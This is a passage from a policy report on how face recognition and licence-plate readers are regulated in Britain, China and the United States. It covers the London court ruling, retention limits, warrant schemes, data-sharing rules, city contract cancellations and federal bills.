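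The policy allows live face recognition at crime hotspots and places where people often go missing, to protect major events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. It sets rules for watchlists and requires senior officers to approve each use after considering its effect on rights, including the right to protest. The claimants argued that police could still scan faces across much of London because they could use "operational experience" to decide what counted as a hotspot. The judges answered that the phrase meant the force's collective experience, used alongside crime data, rather than an officer's hunch, and that the number of people passing a place was not a reason to put a camera there.

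This ruling in favour of face recognition did not decide whether London's use of it was proportionate, because Thompson and Carlo did not argue that point. They also brought no separate claim under equality law. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, points out that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. The judges refused to admit expert evidence about how much of London the policy could cover, because it had no bearing on whether the rules were clear enough. But automation has changed the reach of the cameras, and a policy with clear rules can still let officers scan millions of people.

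The judges also rejected the argument that live face recognition had become materially more intrusive since *Bridges*. Their view is defensible for one passer-by, whose face the software still checks and discards, but it leaves out the increase in the number of people checked. On the day of the judgment, Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the case was set to go to appeal.

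### Plans for a British statute

In London, the police force writes the policy that restrains it and can change that policy. The government now wants Parliament to set the rules. In November 2026, after a public consultation, it announced a new law on biometric technology for police and other public bodies. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the law will give these bodies specific powers and duties, and merge existing oversight roles into a single independent body.

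The new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules from using the technology. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office also promises independent testing for bias and legally based codes of practice for police and for businesses such as shops. Meanwhile, the government is spending £11 million to triple the number of live face recognition vans.

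The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, called face recognition the biggest breakthrough in catching criminals since DNA matching. The government cites the Croydon arrests and the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, where police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders. They arrested seven for breaking the conditions on them and did not arrest the other 79. Officers could hardly have found these people by eye in a crowd of that size, and some of the seven may have been dangerous. Neil Basu, a former head of counterterrorism policing, argued that the technology continues the tradition of fingerprints and DNA. He also argued that an officer still makes the final decision, although this was also true when police questioned Thompson.

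Civil liberties groups object to scanning everyone to find a few people. TechRadar's *Civil liberty groups say the UK police's live facial recognition tech* reports that they call it "intrusive" and "indiscriminate". They have also criticized the spread of live face recognition beyond crime. Home Office documents describe using it for administrative immigration enforcement, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, warned that mistaken records could lead officers to the wrong people. More accurate software would not prevent this, because it would still match people to mistaken records. After *Glukhin*, the government may struggle to show that a breach of immigration rules justifies live face recognition as a violent crime might.

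William Webster, the official who oversees police use of biometrics and cameras, supports the plan but thinks it needs more detail. In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how the law will define necessity and proportionality, who will decide whether a particular use is acceptable, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. When the statement appeared on November 17, the government had not yet put its Police Reform Bill before Parliament. Eight days later, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology, and its *New inquiry* (2026) mentions concerns about bias in face recognition.

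The definition of necessity will matter most. The Home Office says the law will allow face recognition only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area", which could describe almost any busy street. A rule modeled on the AI Act would require police to name the person they were looking for and persuade a judge that the crime was serious enough. It would rule out much of what London's police now do, including many of the arrests that the government cites to support the technology.

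## Laws and designs that set new limits

Britain's planned law mainly concerns facial recognition. In the United States, most of the new rules come from state legislatures and concern license plate readers. Washington State adopted its first rules on the readers in March 2026, and GovTech counts at least 23 other states that have regulated them since 2007. Such bills often fail. Virginia Mercury's *Virginia is 1 of just 3 states that passed license plate reader* (2025) reports that lawmakers in at least 16 states introduced them in 2025, but only Arkansas, Idaho and Virginia enacted one, and California's governor vetoed another.

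### Limits on collecting

Limits on collecting data also restrict later searching, sharing and leaks, because fewer records exist. China's national rules on face recognition, in force since June 1, 2025, forbid face recognition devices in private areas of public places, such as hotel rooms, changing rooms and toilets. Elsewhere in public, operators may install them only where public security requires it, and must put up conspicuous signs. A business may not make face recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work. The rules exempt research and the training of algorithms.

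The rules protect hotel guests better than pedestrians. Police already cite public security as their reason for street cameras, so requiring that purpose probably does little to restrain the purchases that Beraja and colleagues studied. There is little public evidence about compliance. Organizations that hold face data on 100,000 people must register with a provincial regulator, but a passer-by can't tell whether a camera uses facial recognition if its operator doesn't post the required sign.

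### What a retention period does

Washington's Driver Privacy Act, which took effect on March 30, 2026, requires police to delete license plate records after 21 days unless someone has flagged them as evidence. A committee lengthened the period to 21 days after police said they needed more time to work out which records mattered in felony cases (Washington Senate Democrats, 2026). According to the American Immigration Council, the ACLU of Washington called the 21-day limit a compromise, only slightly shorter than the previous norm of 30 days.

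The number of sightings on file at any time is roughly the daily rate multiplied by the retention period. One of the Norfolk drivers was photographed about 475 times in 137 days, or 3.47 times a day:

3.47 × 21 days ≈ 73 sightings

3.47 × 365 days ≈ 1,265 sightings

The table also includes New Hampshire's three-minute limit on keeping license plate reader data, which has exceptions for matches to wanted vehicles, and the ten-day national limit that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has proposed. *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Flock now lets departments keep data for 30 days in many cases.

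| Retention period | Sightings on file | Tuesdays covered |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | usually none | none |
| 10 days | about 35 | 1 or 2 |
| 21 days | about 73 | 3 |
| 30 days | about 104 | 4 or 5 |
| 1 year | about 1,265 | 52 or 53 |

A shorter retention period mostly protects people's more distant past. An officer with a year of records could see a two-month break in a driver's weekly clinic visits. Keeping only 21 days of records would hide that break, but the officer could still see three Tuesday visits, enough to suggest a habit. And 73 sightings are far more than the handful that singled out most people in the studies of phone records. Officers can also get around the limit by saving what they find. An officer who ran the same search every three weeks would have a year of a driver's movements after 18 searches.

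Retention periods barely affect live alerts, because checking a passing plate against a watchlist requires no record of where the car has been. Police could therefore delete every unmatched plate within minutes and still find stolen cars. The ACLU's *Local Automatic License Plate Reader Privacy Model Bill* (2026) lets cities match plates against specified databases but restricts what they store. It also requires police to update their lists in real time, at the start of each shift or whenever updates are available, so that they are less likely to stop a driver whose car is no longer on the list.

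Deleting records quickly can erase them before police hear about a crime. It can also destroy evidence that would clear someone. The ACLU's *Automatic License Plate Reader Privacy Model Bill* (2026), written for states, partly addresses this by letting a defendant or a government agency make a sworn request to preserve data from particular cameras while seeking a court order for it.

Early evidence of compliance with Washington's law comes mostly from those it regulates. Flock says it has begun applying the 21-day limit, according to the public broadcaster OPB's *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (2026). The head of each agency must register its system and certify that it meets the law's requirements, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR) System Registration*. Outsiders will find compliance hard to check because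 the law exempts plate data from public records requests. The exemption keeps a stalker from requesting someone's movements, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation warns in *Open Records Laws Reveal ALPRs' Sprawling Surveillance* (2026) that reporters and residents have used such requests to uncover abuse. A state could protect drivers and still allow scrutiny by publishing search logs with the plates removed.

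### Reasons, warrants and the length of surveillance

Virginia's 2025 law lets police use plate readers only to investigate crimes they reasonably suspect have been committed, look for missing or endangered people, investigate human trafficking, or receive alerts about stolen cars and wanted people. They do not need a warrant. Norfolk's experience suggests that requiring officers to state a reason may do little when nobody verifies what they enter.

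A warrant involves a judge, but requiring one for every search would slow down simple and urgent inquiries. Slobogin (2012), in *Making the Most of United States v. Jones in a Surveillance Society*, proposes a statute in which the justification police need depends on how long they watch. He calls the underlying idea the proportionality principle, which is that the justification for a search should be roughly proportional to its intrusiveness. For watching a particular person or a small place in public, he sets three levels:

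- Up to 20 minutes in total, an officer needs only a good-faith belief that watching will serve a legitimate police purpose.
- From 20 minutes to 48 hours, police need reasonable suspicion and a court order.
- Beyond 48 hours, they need probable cause and a warrant, which they must renew after 30 days.

Under Slobogin's statute, police can act without a judge's approval in an emergency, and breaks in surveillance don't reset the time count. He took the 20-minute threshold from the longest street stop that courts usually allow, and the 48-hour threshold from the deadline for a judge to review an arrest. He admits that such lines are arbitrary, because watching someone for an hour outside a clinic can reveal more than watching for a week outside a warehouse. But officers can follow a rule based on time more easily than one based on how much a search reveals. He thinks his statute does "a passable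 job" of answering the questions that Kerr raised against the mosaic theory.

The proposal is harder to apply to plate readers than to a team of officers, because cameras record a car only for moments at a time. If each of the 73 photographs counted as one second of watching, three weeks of them would add up to little more than a minute, and officers would not need a reason to look at them. Slobogin's separate rule for stored data avoids this result by requiring probable cause for records of activities spread over more than 48 hours and reasonable suspicion for anything shorter. But he wrote it for data that banks, phone companies and other institutions hold, and police often control their own plate records. A legislature that adopted his scheme should specify that duration means the period a search covers, not the time a car spends in front of a camera.

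For surveillance of whole populations, Slobogin would instead have courts defer to a legislature that authorizes it, provided that the people affected had a real say and the rules apply to everyone, including the legislators. Courts would not defer to a program that police started themselves. Norfolk's network would have trouble passing this test, because police expanded it without the city council's involvement. Drivers from elsewhere are a problem for the theory because they do not vote for the legislature that authorizes the surveillance. The Oklahoma deputy, for example, looked up Melisa Kyle because her car had a California plate.

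### Sharing and buying data

A state's limits on surveillance are less effective if police elsewhere can search its camera data. A 2026 Connecticut law addresses this (Chen, 2026, *Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws*). According to the campaign site Stop Flock, in *New Conn. law bars LE from sharing LPR data for immigration enforcement*, agencies may share plate data only with Massachusetts, New York and Rhode Island, on reciprocal terms. They may not share it with out-of-state agencies for investigations of immigration, reproductive care or gender-affirming care. Agencies must report how they use the readers, and the attorney general can enforce the law. Legislators acted after CT Insider found that out-of-state agencies had searched Connecticut's Flock data thousands of times for reasons such as "ICE" and "immigration".

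It is too early to judge compliance in Connecticut, but Illinois police shared data with federal immigration agents despite a state law against it. A list of permitted states is easier to enforce than a list of forbidden purposes, because software can block every agency in Texas but can't detect whether an officer in New York who types "investigation" as the reason for a search is looking for an immigrant.

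Police can also buy data that private companies have collected. Washington State requires its agencies to get a warrant before obtaining license plate data from a private vendor. A state has much less control over federal agencies. In May 2026, the FBI was preparing to spend $36 million on nationwide plate-reader surveillance, according to the privacy group EPIC (2026).

### Checking before a stop

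In Virginia, an alert from a plate reader does not by itself justify stopping a car. The officer must either have independent grounds for suspicion or confirm that the plate or other identifying features match the database entry behind the alert. Confirming the match takes a few seconds and should catch most misread plates. There is little evidence on whether officers do it, since skipping the check leaves no trace unless the stop goes wrong.

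The check can't catch a wrong inference from a correct reading, and it is weak when police are looking for a type of car. Lindsey Isaacs of Florida told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that she had spent 13 days in jail because of plate-reader data. Smalley reports that her car was the same model as one linked to a crime a few miles away. An officer comparing the two cars would have found a match. To protect people like Isaacs, a law would have to require evidence besides the camera's before an arrest, as Maryland does for face recognition.

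### Friction on purpose

Engineers sometimes deliberately make a system slower than it could be to protect a value such as fairness or trust. The law professor Paul Ohm and the computer scientist Jonathan Frankle call this "desirable inefficiency" in their 2018 paper, *Desirable Inefficiency*. One of their examples is a stock exchange that sends orders through 38 miles of coiled cable. The delay of about a third of a millisecond keeps the fastest traders from exploiting everyone else. Another is Bitcoin, which makes computers solve pointless puzzles so that nobody can easily rewrite its record of payments.

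Applied to surveillance, the idea would restore some of the effort that automation removed. Hawley's Stop Flock Abuse Act would require officers to get written approval before each search. If each approval took ten minutes, the Georgia police chief's roughly 600 searches for his former girlfriend and her daughter would have taken 100 hours, and someone might have questioned them. The delay would hardly matter in a murder investigation, but the law would need an exception for kidnappings. In a case like the chief's, approval would also have to come from outside the department, because he could have approved his own searches.

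Limits written into law or software are easier to remove than the labor of tailing people. A legislature can quickly repeal an approval rule, but it could never vote to reduce the number of officers needed to follow someone. Software settings can change even faster and with less notice. Flock Safety (2026) is applying Washington's limits through safeguards in its platform. The company can therefore enforce a rule statewide without retraining every officer, but it could also loosen the settings for every agency at once if the law changed.

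Statutes that limit surveillance can be repealed, but the old practical limits were not very durable either. Police departments got around them by subscribing to automated surveillance services, often without a public vote, and many residents learned of it only afterward. Repealing a statute at least happens in public, where people can object.

Some new limits also protect people more than others after they end. If a state repeals a warrant requirement, police can immediately search the whole archive. Repealing a 21-day retention limit gives them only the last three weeks of records and whatever the cameras record from then on, because older records have already been deleted. Deletion therefore protects people's past movements even from later governments, as long as nobody has kept a copy.

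Suppliers can also set limits by refusing to let customers use their products in certain ways. The AI company Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company requested a rehearing on October 13. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply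 Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). A limit set by a supplier matters most when its product is hard to replace, and even then it lasts only until the company changes its mind or the government finds another supplier.

### Cities that canceled and the bills in Congress

Many American cities have rejected the cameras entirely. Tokson wrote in November 2026 that more than 80 had canceled or declined to renew plate-reader contracts. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* reports that Secure Justice, a group that opposes such surveillance, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026. The counts may differ partly because Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions as well as cancellations. Even the higher figure is small compared with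 the more than 6,000 agencies in Flock's data-sharing network.

Opposition to license plate readers crosses party lines. Fortune (2026) reports that left-leaning Tempe, Arizona, switched off its readers on a Wednesday in August and said it would not look for another supplier. Three hours later, the nearby right-leaning town of Cave Creek did the same.

Canceling a contract does not always end the surveillance. Smalley reports that some police departments have left Flock and signed up with a competitor. *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Flock has kept cameras running after communities canceled, and that some police have unplugged or removed the cameras themselves. In St. Lucie County, Florida, officials found 14 Flock cameras that they had not known about and had issued no permits for.

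The Atlanta Focal's *Bipartisan Push in Congress to Rein In License Plate Cameras* (2026) counted at least nine pending or expected proposals in Congress by November 10. The broadest is the Ban Flock Act, which Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senators Bernie Sanders and Jeff Merkley released on October 2. According to Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders, Merkley Unveil Ban Flock Act* (2026), it would forbid federal agencies to use plate readers and block federal funding for state and local governments that use them. Despite its name, the act would not make the cameras illegal, so a city willing to give up the money could keep them.

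Several Republican bills are narrower. The Flock-Off Act would bar federal funding for license plate readers, according to Police1's *Bipartisan 'Flock-Off Act' would block federal funding for ALPR systems*. Agencies would have 180 days to take down or switch off cameras bought with federal money, though the bill exempts those used for tolls and border security. Representative Greg Steube's bill would generally require federal agencies to get a warrant to use networked readers. Hawley's bill would let local police keep their cameras but ban face recognition on them and require audits by supervisors, in addition to its ten-day limit and approval rule.

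Campaigners disagree about whether rules are enough. The ACLU published model legislation to regulate license plate readers in February 2026, but by September its senior policy counsel, Chad Marlow, was telling a Senate subcommittee that the best protection was to ban them. Supporters of a ban argue that police have repeatedly broken the rules, and that almost any rule leaves the network in place for someone to misuse later.

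Defenders reply that a ban would give up real benefits to prevent abuses that better supervision could catch. As Reason summarizes their case, the readers help police detect, investigate and deter crime, and are an affordable "force multiplier" that lets a department do more with the officers it has. Mourtgos and Adams estimated an 11% fall in car theft, which supports part of this claim. A city could probably keep some of the benefit without a large archive by relying on alerts for stolen cars, but investigators could no longer look up a car they began to suspect only after the crime. The estimate does not separate the effect of alerts from that of stored records, so it can't show how much a very short retention period would hamper crime-fighting.
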